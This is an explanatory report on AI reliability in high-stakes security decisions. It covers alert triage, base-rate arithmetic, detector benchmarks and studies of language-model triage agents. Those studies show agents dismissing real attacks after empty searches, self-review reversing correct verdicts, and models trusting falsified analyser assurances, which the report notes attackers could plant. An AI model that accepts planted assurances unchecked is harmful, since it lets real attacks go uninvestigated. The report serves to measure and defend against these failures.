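# AI reliability in high-stakes operational decisions: missed attacks, wrong recommendations and unpredictable behaviour

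## What these systems decide and what reliability means

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) in many decisions where a mistake can do serious harm and there is little time to catch it. Security teams use it to sort warnings of possible intrusions, banks to screen payments, utilities to monitor pumps and turbines, and armed forces to turn sensor data into recommended actions. Such a system is reliable to the extent that it gives correct, consistent and predictable results under the conditions in which people use it. An unreliable system may miss a real attack, recommend the wrong action, or give different answers to the same question. Cybersecurity offers the best measurements, because researchers can replay logs from real work through a system and check its results against known answers.

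### From detector to action

A large organisation's computers constantly log events such as log-ins, downloads and programs starting up. These logs go into a security information and event management (SIEM) system, where staff can search them. Detectors read the logs and raise an alert when activity looks suspicious. The alert goes to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches for attacks and responds to them. The team first decides whether to close the alert or escalate it to an analyst for investigation, a step called triage. The investigation produces a recommendation, such as taking a laptop off the network. Once someone approves the recommendation, a person or program carries it out.

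The *Penalty Notice* (2025) from Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), traces one alert almost hour by hour at Capita, an outsourcing company whose work includes administering pensions. On 22 March 2023 a Capita employee unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. Within ten minutes the detection software had picked up the activity, sent an alert to the SIEM and opened a task for the SOC. The alert was a good one, with the second-highest severity grade, the identity of the device, plain phrases like "Credential Access", and a runbook, a written procedure for the analyst to follow.

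Nobody acted on the alert for more than two days, although Capita's target for such an alert was one hour. After four hours and 21 minutes, the attacker logged on with a domain administrator account, one of the most powerful on the network. The SOC quarantined the laptop after about 58 hours, when the attacker no longer needed it. A week after the download, the attacker began copying data out. The ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025) reports that the attacker stole the information of 6.6 million people.

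The detector worked in this case, and no AI made an error. The SOC was understaffed, and since November 2022 it had answered fewer than 30% of alerts of that grade on time. Backlogs like this are a large part of why organisations want to automate triage. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts at operational scale process tens of thousands of alerts a day, and that the vast majority turn out not to be real threats. Many are benign triggers, where a rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity is legitimate in that particular organisation. Someone has to check the local context before closing them. A needless escalation wastes an analyst's time, but a wrong closure is worse because nobody may look at the alert again.

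### Detectors, agents and automatic response

People call software at every point in this chain "AI", which confuses arguments about it. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) make this complaint about military debates in *Stop Saying "AI"*, because a sound criticism of one type of system often does not apply to another. For operational decisions, it helps to distinguish three types of system because they fail in different ways: statistical detectors, which produce a score; language-model agents, which investigate and explain; and automatic response systems, which act.

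A statistical detector turns activity into a number. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) built several and ran them on a simulated company that produces about 415,000 log events a day. Some learn what is normal for each person, device or service and flag whatever is new or unusually large. A further stage combines weak signals into a risk score *r* for each person or device. A new signal of weight *w* moves the score to 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*), so two signals of weight 0.5 in quick succession bring it to 0.75, above the alert threshold of 0.7. But the score halves every six hours, so the same two signals six hours apart reach only 0.625, and no alert goes out. A detector's mistakes tend to be scores that fall on the wrong side of a threshold, with little or no explanation.

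A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that can call tools such as log searches over several steps before it answers. Tsegai and colleagues distinguish agents from earlier automation by their ability to choose what evidence to gather. An agent chooses its next search based on the last result, whereas older systems may take in plenty of context but process it by a fixed procedure and do not fetch more when the evidence is thin. An agent also gives its reasons in ordinary language, so an analyst can read them and overrule it. Agents took roughly one to six seconds per alert in Canale's measurements, compared with about a millionth of a second per event for simple pattern matching. This slowness is one reason they are used near the end of the chain.

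An agent that is free to choose its evidence can fail in new ways. It can search in the wrong place, stop too early, or write a persuasive case for the wrong verdict. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, point out that the written reasoning may not match the process that produced the conclusion. They count a correct answer after invalid reasoning as a failure. This standard is reasonable because the analyst uses the reasons to decide whether to believe the answer. By the same standard, an agent that finds its evidence incomplete and passes the case to a person has worked correctly.

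Automatic response kills a process, isolates a laptop or locks an account, and its errors take effect without anyone's agreement. It can cut off a machine that the business needs, or it can do too little. Capita told the ICO that its software had stopped the malicious process immediately, although the company's earlier replies had not mentioned this and the incident log did not make it clear. The process had still run long enough to download two more pieces of malware, and the SOC had no way to isolate the laptop automatically.

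Closing an alert is also an action if nobody reviews closed alerts, so a triage agent with permission to close them is already an automatic system. Designers can restrain the agent with a policy gate, a fixed rule outside the model that limits which decisions the model may make alone. In one of Canale's designs, the model may close an alert only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9 and the risk score is below 0.9.

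### The same chain in other fields

Most of this also applies outside computer security. For example, a bank customer might send a large sum to an account she has never paid before. A model scores the payment for fraud, a rule holds it because the score is over a limit, an investigator looks at her history, and the bank releases or refuses the payment.

In the control room of a waterworks, software compares the level in a tank with the level that the pumps' flow should produce, and raises an alarm when the two differ. The operator has to work out whether a sensor has failed, a pipe has burst or somebody is tampering with the controls, and then decide whether to shut a valve. Errors can also arise as information passes between components, so the final action can be wrong even though no single component appears to have failed. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that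 retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model that presents it as current, and a technician who follows it.

Military headquarters use decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend an action while a person formally decides. According to Wood and colleagues, armed forces have had such systems since the 1970s, and the first were intricate decision trees. Newer ones use machine learning to identify vehicles and weapons in sensor feeds. They then assemble a picture of the situation, and can generate possible courses of action and rank them for the commander. How much the person's formal decision adds depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking.

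### Four questions about reliability

Pan and colleagues define AI reliability as dependable performance of an intended function over a stated period and under stated operating conditions, supported by evidence. Anyone who calls a system reliable in this sense therefore has to specify what counts as a failure, where and on whom the system will operate, and what tests support the claim. If the operator later changes the model, the instructions or a tool, the old test results may no longer apply.

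Most of what an operator needs to know is whether the answer is right, whether it stays the same when the question is repeated, whether it holds when conditions change, and whether failures stay small and foreseeable. For AI agents, the most developed set of reliability measures is in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by a Princeton group (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It uses four dimensions borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The paper treats correctness as capability and measures it separately, so describing whether an answer is right requires separate terms.

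**Is the answer right?** A missed attack, or false negative, is a real attack that the system or its user judges harmless. A false alarm, or false positive, is harmless activity that the system or its user takes for an attack. Recall is the share of real attacks that the system catches, and the miss rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of escalated alerts that are real attacks. Accuracy is a poor guide because the base rate, the share of all cases that are real attacks, is so low that a system could close every case as harmless and still be right nearly every time. Because a single attack can set off several alerts, Canale measures recall per attack and precision per alert. A model that wrongly closes one alert has not missed the attack if another alert from the same attack still reaches an analyst.

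An agent is consistent if it gets the same result each time it repeats a task. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by running each task several times, taking the success rate *p*, and scoring the task's consistency as (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always fails scores 1, as does one that always succeeds, because the score measures consistency separately from correctness. Suppose two agents are each right 80% of the time. If one fails on the same fifth of tasks at every attempt, it scores 1, while one with a one-in-five chance of failing on any task scores 0.36. An operator can identify the tasks the first agent fails and send them to a person, but can't do this for the second agent because it could fail on any task.

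The extra measures are needed even for a very capable model, because two agents with equal accuracy can differ in the way this example shows. Rabanser and colleagues accept one exception, a model with 100% accuracy, which would be reliable without them.

Robustness is how well a system stays accurate when conditions change. It is measured as accuracy under altered conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, with a maximum of 1. The Princeton group makes tools time out or return errors, changes date formats and field names, and rewords instructions without changing their meaning. These tests cover accidental changes but not deliberate attacks, which is a serious omission for a SOC because its opponents are trying to go unnoticed. Pan and colleagues include adversarial conditions among those an operator must specify, and security needs this wider version. Robustness also covers drift,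 where the data or the attacks change over time and make a system less accurate.

Whether people can foresee a system's failures depends largely on the confidence it attaches to its answers. Calibration measures how closely that confidence matches how often the system is right. If it is well calibrated, nine in ten of the verdicts it gives at 90% confidence should be correct. But a system that states 80% confidence for every alert and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence is useless for choosing which alerts to double-check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, which is how often the success has the higher confidence across all pairs of one success and one failure.

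To measure the size of failures, they multiply the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the breach, then subtract the result from 1. An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, always at maximum severity, scores 0.99. That score looks excellent but may hide a disaster, so they leave safety out of their overall reliability average and treat it as a separate hard limit.

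Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability rose only a little. The tests covered general research tasks and airline customer service, so they do not show how well the same models would triage alerts. But the results are a reason not to infer reliability from rising accuracy. How much reliability is enough depends on how much authority the model has. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts on its own.

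### How far use has gone

Many security teams have adopted AI without waiting for such measures. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports a survey of 536 IT and security professionals by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. In it, 78% reported active use of AI in security strategy, up from 50% a year earlier. Among the users, only 27% described a mature deployment in daily operations, while 21% were still experimenting and 7% let AI run with very little oversight. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* page, a software vendor's summary of a separate SANS survey, similarly reports that 79% of SOCs use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

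Sixty-three percent of practitioners in the AI survey reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, compared with 45% in 2025. They complained of false alarms, trouble recognising new threats, and confident output that was wrong. Roughly two-thirds said an AI security tool's guidance had led their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past 12 months: 23% one to five times, 20% six to ten times, 13% eleven to twenty times, and 9% more than twenty times. Another 32% said this had never happened.

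In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human*, Bromiley said that practitioners are comfortable letting AI classify threats but far less comfortable letting it confirm a real one. "Comfortable" seems too strong, since only 49% expressed confidence in AI classifying threats without human involvement. Confidence was lower for AI triaging alerts (37%) and confirming that a threat is real (30%).

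All of these figures are self-reported by people whose organisations use AI or plan to. Bromiley works for a security vendor, and the SANS Institute (2026) lists 14 sponsors of the survey, including Google and Microsoft. A larger problem is that the survey doesn't give the total number of recommendations the tools made, so error rates can't be calculated. Twenty pieces of bad guidance would be far more serious out of fifty than out of fifty thousand. Dave Shackleford, a SANS instructor who comments in the report, attributes the rise from 45% to 63% to teams finally running AI at a scale large enough to expose its flaws, so the rise may not mean that the tools got worse.

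Respondents may also undercount missed attacks. A team notices bad guidance when it sends people to investigate the wrong thing, but nothing alerts the team when the AI closes a real attack as harmless. The team would have to look for the mistake to find it. Only 25% of practitioners said their organisation tracks recall, while 45% said it tracks the time and money saved.

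## Why rare attacks are easy to miss

Wrong closures are hard to notice partly because so few alerts come from real attacks. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day and 10 of them come from real attacks, a base rate of 0.1%. Its triage system escalates 95% of the alerts from real attacks (its recall) and 5% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate).

The system escalates an average of 9.5 of the ten real alerts each day, so it misses one every two days. It also escalates 5% of the 9,990 harmless alerts, or about 500. Only 9.5 of the 509 escalated alerts are real, which is a precision of just under 2%. An analyst has to read more than 50 false alarms for every real alert.

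### The base-rate argument

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general result. For a base rate *b*, recall *R* and false-alarm rate *F*:

precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

The numerator is the share of all alerts that are both real and escalated. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but escalated. When *b* is tiny, 1 − *b* is almost 1, so precision depends mainly on the false-alarm rate. In the example, perfect recall would raise precision only from 1.9% to 2.0%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 16%. For half of the escalated alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

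Stefan Axelsson applied this arithmetic to intrusion detectors in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small site that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If a detector caught both and raised a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, about two in three alarms would be real. If it raised a false alarm on one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and by then, Axelsson wrote, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". He assumed these volumes rather than measuring them, but the argument holds wherever attacks are rare. The result surprises people because they tend to judge a test by its accuracy and forget the base rate, an error known as the base-rate fallacy.

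The same arithmetic makes closures look excellent. The system in the example closes about 9,490 alerts a day, and 99.995% of those closures are correct. A system that closed every alert unread would be correct 99.9% of the time. The percentages are close, but the second system misses twenty times as many real alerts. Overall accuracy is misleading here, because it is 95% for the system that does some triage and 99.9% for the one that does none. When no alarm sounds, there is almost certainly no attack, however poor the detector, which Axelsson calls the base-rate fallacy in reverse. A supervisor who rechecked 100 random closures a day would find a wrong one about twice a year.

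### Base rates in real security teams

The base rate can be lower than in the example. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, analysed the network alerts of a working SOC. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a paper on how teams maintain detection rules, summarises such measurements as 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% corresponded to true attacks, 27% to failed attack attempts and 49% to benign triggers.

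At a base rate of 0.01%, the triage system in the example would have a precision of about 0.2%. If the SOC also counted failed attempts as attacks, the base rate would be 27%, and the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of 88% without any improvement in the system. Anyone comparing two products on precision therefore needs to know what each test counted as an attack and how common attacks were in it.

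The names of the measures can also mislead. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) reports a "false-positive rate" of 14.2% for a team of language-model agents and 24.9% for a single agent with tools. The paper computes this rate on alerts that the agents judged to need no action, so it seems closer to a rate of wrong closures than to the share of harmless alerts that the agents escalated. A buyer who assumed the second meaning would expect 14.2% to produce about 1,400 false alarms a day in the example, and could get the wrong answer by using it as *F* in Bayes' rule.

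The formula also treats false alarms as random, but many have recurring causes. In *99% False Positives* by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, security practitioners attributed most of their false alarms to benign triggers. If a backup job sets off the same rule every night, a team can reduce *F* with little effort by writing an exception for it. But *The Exclusion Ratchet* points out that an exception narrows the rule permanently, whereas triage affects only the alerts the rule produces. An intruder whose activity fits the exception will not raise an alert.

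### When an alert is worth escalating

Low precision does not prove that a system escalates too much, because a missed attack usually costs far more than a wasted investigation. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is a real attack, C_false the cost of investigating a harmless alert, and C_miss the extra damage from missing an attack instead of catching it. Escalating the alert has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, and closing it has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Escalation is the cheaper choice when

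*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a wasted investigation costs £50 and a missed attack costs £1 million, the threshold above which an alert is worth investigating is about a 0.005% chance that it is real, or one in 20,000. In the example, about one in 19,000 of the alerts that the system closes is real, which is just above the threshold. The SOC would therefore do better to escalate all 10,000 alerts than to accept the system's closures.

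No ordinary team could read that many alerts. The £50 figure applies only when analysts have time to spare. In a busy SOC, each false alarm keeps someone from reading another alert, which may be real. Capita's understaffed SOC was in this position. False alarms therefore do more harm as the queue grows, and a threshold that suits a quiet day may be much too low on a busy one.

The rule can also show what a system's designer has implicitly assumed about how bad each kind of error is. Canale trained a small triage model that earned 1 point for closing a harmless alert and 0 for sending it to review. It lost 1 point for closing an attack and earned 0.5 for sending it to review. Compared with the correct choice, a needless review loses 1 point and a missed attack loses 1.5, so the threshold is 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 0.4. Under this scheme the model does best by closing an alert that has a 39% chance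 of being an attack. A security manager would probably not choose to treat a missed attack as only 1.5 times as bad as a needless review.

The rule is hard to apply in practice because *p* has to be a real probability, and many detectors produce scores between 0 and 1 that only look like probabilities. Canale checked some with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the actual outcome. A detector that gave every alert 0.5 would get a Brier score of 0.25, and one of Canale's better methods for ranking alerts got 0.24. An operator could use that method's scores to decide which alert to read first, but not to compare expected costs.

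### Counting alerts and counting attacks

The system in the example misses one real alert every two days, but it doesn't miss the attack if another alert from the same attack reaches an analyst. Suppose an attack raises three alerts and the system has an independent 5% chance of closing each. The probability that it closes all three is 0.05³, or one in 8,000.

Assuming that these errors are independent is optimistic. If the system closes the first alert because it accepts a false explanation for the activity, it may well accept the same explanation for the other two. If the errors always occur together, the system still misses 5% of attacks despite the extra alerts.

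Measuring recall per alert can also hide a missed attack. Suppose one noisy attack produces nine of the day's ten real alerts and a quiet attack produces the tenth. A system that wrongly closes only the tenth alert misses the quiet attack. Its recall is 50% per attack but 90% per alert, and most dashboards would show the per-alert figure.

Neither count includes attacks that raise no alert, because triage recall covers only the attacks that detectors flag. If detectors flag 70% of attacks and triage keeps 95% of those, the two stages together catch 66.5%. Better triage could raise that to 70% at most.

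### Recall within an alert budget

A SOC's analysts can read only a limited number of alerts, so it makes sense to judge a detector by the attacks it finds within that limit. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research on filtering alerts, describes a similar goal of missing as few attacks as possible while removing at least a required share of alerts. Canale sets the limit as an alert budget, the number of false alarms a day that the analysts have time to read. To measure recall within a budget of ten, Canale sorts the alerts from the highest score to the lowest and calculates the share of attacks that appear before the false alarms exceed ten a day.

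The simulated company in Canale's study has 200 people, 343 laptops and other devices, and 23 services running on 166 machines. Its design follows what Google has published about its infrastructure. Canale planted 26 types of attack. In one, an account appears in Zurich and then in São Paulo 40 minutes later. In another, a service reads a dataset at 10 to 30 times its usual volume. The simulation also contains legitimate work that resembles an attack, such as emergency repairs and nightly backups. Because Canale planted the attacks, the study has a complete list of them, which no real SOC has.

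This control limits how far the results apply to real organisations. The study is a preprint by one author, who designed both the attacks and the detectors. Every system in the simulated company keeps logs, and tables connect each device to its owner and each job to its service. Real organisations rarely have such complete records. The simulation also has about 35 attacks a day on 200 people, far more than a real company would face, so its precision figures would not hold there. Canale describes the positive results as best cases.

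The table shows five of the detection methods, averaged over ten simulated periods.

| Method | Recall at its normal setting | False alarms a day | Recall within ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures of known bad activity | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Baselines of each user's or service's normal behaviour | 56% | 317 | 7% |
| Correlation rules with exceptions for harmless activity | 60% | 62 | 52% |
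| Combined signals, weighted by rarity | 62% | 30 | 49% |
| Combined signals from tuned rules and baselines, shared across linked people, devices and services | 71% | 19 | 71% |

Signatures have the highest recall in the table but are useless within the budget. Even if analysts accepted 100 false alarms a day, they would see only 1% of the attacks. A signature examines one event at a time, so a rule that flags programs attaching themselves to other programs will also flag an engineer's performance profiler. The attacks do trigger alerts, but nothing ranks those alerts above the false alarms.

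Weighting signals by rarity helps because a rule that fires constantly carries little information. Canale divides a signal's score by 1 + *f*/10, where *f* is the number of times its rule fires in a day. A signal from a rule that fires 90 times a day therefore keeps a tenth of its original score. This discount produced 30 false alarms a day, compared with 290 under a milder discount, with no loss of recall.

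Combining signals across identities matters most for attacks that cross several systems. In one of the planted attacks, an engineer uses emergency access without an emergency, then opens sessions on user data. The evidence is in separate logs, some under the engineer's name and some under the services involved. The linked method passes 40% of a signal's weight to neighbouring people, devices and services, so signals from different logs can add up.

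Canale tested the effect of the links by switching the sharing off while keeping the same attacks and signals. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, the links raised recall on attacks that crossed systems from 0.62 to 0.81. Recall on attacks confined to one layer of the company's systems rose only from 0.63 to 0.66, which is good evidence that the links produced the gain. The links also made more work for analysts, who had to open an average of 4.3 case files for each detected attack in the recommended design, compared with 2.2 without the links, because each linked person or device could raise its own alert.

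Recall within a budget slightly overstates how well every method would perform in practice, because Canale uses the known answers to set the threshold at the tenth false alarm, while a real team has to set it beforehand. When Canale fixed the thresholds on three simulated periods and applied them to seven others, the best methods kept almost all their recall, but each exceeded ten false alarms a day in two to four of the seven periods.

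Growth is a harder problem. Canale multiplied the people and traffic by ten and kept the budget at ten false alarms a day. In the pipeline tested, which sends severe rule matches straight to analysts and combines the other signals, recall within the budget fell from 0.62 to 0.32, though computing cost per event hardly changed. Axelsson anticipated a similar problem in 2000, when he argued that log volumes would grow faster than intrusions. A company ten times larger might also hire more analysts, so the result is best read as the effect of growth on a team that stays the same size.

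None of the methods that worked within a budget found bulk copying that showed up only as unusual volume in a single log, because no detector had a baseline for that log's normal volume. Canale then added baselines for each user or service, table and hour of the day, and the pipeline found 29 of 39 such attacks with no extra false alarms. The hour mattered because nightly backups move so much data that a baseline covering the whole day flags them as attacks and misses most real copying between sites.

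Canale's results were much worse on real logs. The study used 58 days of log-in records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, during which a red team (authorised testers) attacked the network. Behaviour baselines found 37% of the red team's activity but raised 32,000 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, the ordinary methods found none of it, and a version with an added neural network produced one correct alert, which covered 19 of the 169 cases. The red team's log-ins looked like the millions of legitimate log-ins by people using a machine for the first time, and there was no second log source to tell them apart.

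## How a triage agent closes a real attack

A triage agent can dismiss a real attack that a detector has caught. Tsegai and colleagues describe an attacker's program that tried a long list of page names on a web server to find out which ones existed, a technique called directory enumeration. One of its requests set off an alert, and a language-model agent searched the logs for the page name in that alert. The program had tried that name only once, so the search returned only the original alert. The agent judged the activity harmless, two other agents assigned to check its work agreed, and the system closed the alert.

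The agent chose a poor search. Each name in such a sweep may appear only once, so searching for the sender's address would have been more likely to find the other attempts. Most triage agents work in this kind of loop: they read the alert, choose a search, read the result, then search again or decide. A poor search early on can make a wrong decision to close the alert look well supported.

### A test of the whole investigation

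Many tests of security agents supply the evidence with the question, so the agent doesn't have to choose what to search for. Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH to test that choice too. They replayed four days of recorded logs through a working SIEM, which raised alerts on both attacks and ordinary activity. The agent receives one alert and tools to list related alerts, search for a user name or address, count alerts over a period, look for unusual patterns, and look up which machine an identifier belongs to. It must then escalate or dismiss the alert and give its reasons.

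The main sample has 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. The team ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on every alert, using five common methods of organising a model's reasoning. The table's figures for ReAct and Self-Refine follow from other counts in the paper.

| Approach | How it reaches a verdict | Attack alerts dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three tool calls and decides in one pass | 40.4% |
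| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search, up to five times | 51.6% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict | 54.2% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, criticises its own verdict and revises it | 51.1% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, writes and answers checking questions, then revises | 70.2% |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest approach, did best. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert and missed far more attack alerts. Direct-Prompt also had a very high threshold for escalating alerts. Its scores imply that it sent analysts only one of the 1,022 harmless alerts.

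Missing evidence explains few of these errors. In most cases, the model could have recognised the attack if it had investigated differently. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were escalated by at least one of the five approaches, which all used the same model and tools. Tsegai and colleagues also found only three attack alerts whose log line matched a harmless one in everything but the time and process number.

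### When a search finds nothing

The clearest pattern in the records of these investigations is that the agents dismissed attack alerts far more often when their searches returned nothing. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts (69 of 70) when none of its searches returned any records, and 30.3% (47 of 155) when at least one did. Direct-Prompt showed the same pattern a little less strongly, dismissing 80.0% and 27.6% respectively.

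An empty result shows only that nothing matched that particular search. The agent may have searched for the wrong name or over too short a period. In 1,148 investigations across the five approaches, the agent found no records at all and dismissed the alert. In 211 of them (18.4%), the alert came from the attack. Attack alerts made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so an alert dismissed this way was about as likely to be real as one picked at random. The agents treated empty searches as a sign that an alert was harmless, although they were almost no evidence of that.

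A team could easily overlook this habit, because 937 of those 1,148 dismissals were correct. In a real SOC, where attacks are much rarer, nearly all such dismissals would be correct.

Searching for longer did not fix the problem. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. The empty results may not be the cause, since alerts with little activity around them may be harder to judge for other reasons. But on the 120 attack alerts for which both agents found some records, they performed similarly: Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79. ReAct seems to have done worse overall because its extra searches came back empty more often.

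A careful analyst would also investigate more before dismissing an alert than before escalating it, since an escalated alert gets a second review. None of the five approaches did this consistently. The average number of tool calls before the two decisions differed by at most 25%, and four of the five approaches found fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation. Part of that gap comes from the empty-search problem, because an agent that dismisses alerts when it finds nothing will have less evidence for its dismissals. But no approach had a rule requiring more evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it.

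### Reviewing its own verdict

In this test, asking a model to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts during its review, correcting 16 wrong ones and making 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 correct ones wrong.

The two reviews introduced different errors. Self-Refine raised the number of false alarms from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification reversed correct verdicts on real attacks, so the number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, 74 of them after rereading the same evidence and finding no new records.

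Models can also fail to check the output of other tools. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied this in code auditing, where a model decides whether software contains a security flaw. They gave models pairs of functions, each a flawed function and its repaired version, along with notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. They falsified some of the notes to report a missing safety check as present (a false assurance) or an existing check as missing (a false alarm). The model could have found either error by reading the code.

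The model deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed functions with true notes and 64% with false assurances. Liu and Gao then tested seven more models, and false assurances significantly reduced detection in four of them, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations, and improved it in two. The alarm directed the model to a particular line, where it found the supposedly missing check.

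Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it directly to verify each claim, it refuted 79% of the claims in the false alarms and 76% of those in the false assurances. So the model could usually spot a false assurance but often didn't check for one unless asked. Liu and Gao suggest that the model moves on after an assurance because, unlike an alarm, it doesn't give the model something to search for, though they call this an interpretation that the experiment doesn't show directly.

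Telling the model to be sceptical did not reliably help. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points on the functions Liu and Gao used to choose that wording. On new functions the gain was only 8 points, which could have been chance. Checking each claim in a separate call, then showing the model which claims had failed, worked better. It raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% on functions the team had not used before. A second model gained 6 points, which could also have been chance.

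These results may not fully apply to alert triage, because the models were auditing code and saw each function in isolation. But a SOC agent receives many similar assurances, such as a low severity grade or a clean malware scan. The results are a good reason to have the agent verify these assurances before relying on them, and the possibility that an attacker wrote them is another.

### Making an alert harder to close

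Tsegai and colleagues used what they had learned about these failures to design AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis). The system divides the work among four components, which share a record they can add to but not overwrite.

- **The Strategist** is a language-model agent that decides what to search for. After at most five tool calls, it has to commit to a verdict, cite the evidence for it and state its confidence.
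- **The Executor** is an ordinary program that runs the searches. It records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed to run, so that an agent can't confuse a broken search with an empty one.
- **The Adversary** is a second agent, which receives the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict, or for specific missing evidence that could change it.
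- **The Judge** is a third agent, which either makes the final decision or sends the case back with a note of what is missing. After three rounds it has to decide.

The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To close one, it needs either evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closing. Under its instructions, finding no evidence of an attack is not enough to close an alert, and a missed attack counts as much worse than a needless escalation.

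In one example, a user logged in to an email server seven times in three minutes from a single internal address. The Strategist called this an attack with 95% confidence, because the log-ins were too close together for a person. The Adversary objected that no log-ins had failed or come from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

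On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same GPT-4.1 model, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, or 3.1%. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, comprising 218 real attacks and 12 false alarms. It investigated more before closing an alert than before escalating one, averaging 4.8 tool calls compared with 2.3. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents, or roughly $1,100 a day for a SOC with 10,000 daily alerts.

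The debate between the agents did not catch any extra attacks, because the Strategist had already flagged every attack alert that AIDA caught. The Adversary and Judge did cut the false alarms from 43 to 12. The Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time closing a harmless alert that the Strategist had marked for escalation. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the Strategist working alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, as many as the full system, while processing less than a fifth as much text.

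The Strategist probably did better than the five earlier approaches because it searched better and had better instructions. Only 10 of its 225 attack investigations included a search that returned no results, compared with 97 to 208 for each of the others. It is instructed to try different terms and time periods when it finds little, and warned that the alert may contain the only evidence of scanning activity. The paper includes the instructions for AIDA's agents but not for the other five approaches, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement a better prompt alone would have produced.

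### How far to trust the AIDA result

Nearly all the attack alerts in the test are of one kind, which is its biggest weakness. Two rules that fire when a web server returns an error produced 220 of the 225, and none of the harmless alerts in the sample came from either rule. A simple filter with no AI that escalated everything from those two rules and closed everything else would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, beating AIDA on both counts.

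AIDA's agents had no information about this pattern, so the score still reflects real investigation. But the sample hardly tests a hard part of triage, which is telling an attack from ordinary work when both set off the same rule. AIDA caught 217 of the 220 alerts from directory enumeration and a similar scan for weaknesses in WordPress, a website-building program. It caught one of the five alerts from other stages of the attack. Five is too few to conclude anything, but they included the attacker's attempts to gain greater control of a machine, which a SOC would very much want to see. The developers also adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days, so it had an advantage on this kind of attack.

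The miss rates are also measured per alert, and all 225 attack alerts came from a single campaign. Even Chain-of-Verification, the worst of the five approaches, escalated 67 of them, so any of these agents would have given an analyst a chance to discover the attack. A 40% miss rate per alert is much more dangerous when an intruder sets off only one or two alerts.

Tsegai and colleagues also tested AIDA, with the same instructions, on a second set of recordings that covered a wider range of attacks. It caught 19 of 20 attack alerts, missing the page-name search described at the start of this section, and wrongly flagged two of 317 harmless alerts as attacks. This is encouraging, but the recordings come from the same family of datasets, and the team did not run the other five approaches on them.

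GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so newer models might make fewer of these mistakes. Results in AIDA varied widely between models. Qwen3.5, a small open model with 9 billion parameters, matched GPT-4.1 on the 300-alert test. Llama 3.1, an older model of about the same size, caught only 9% of the attack alerts. Gemma 4 caught all of them, but more than a third of its escalations were false alarms. Operators can't assume that a workflow like this will keep working when they change the model.

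### Closing an attack with the evidence in view

Better searches would not prevent every wrong closure. In Canale's simulated company, the triage model did not have to search, because it received each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and information about the people and devices involved. The alerts came from the method that combines signals and weights them by rarity.

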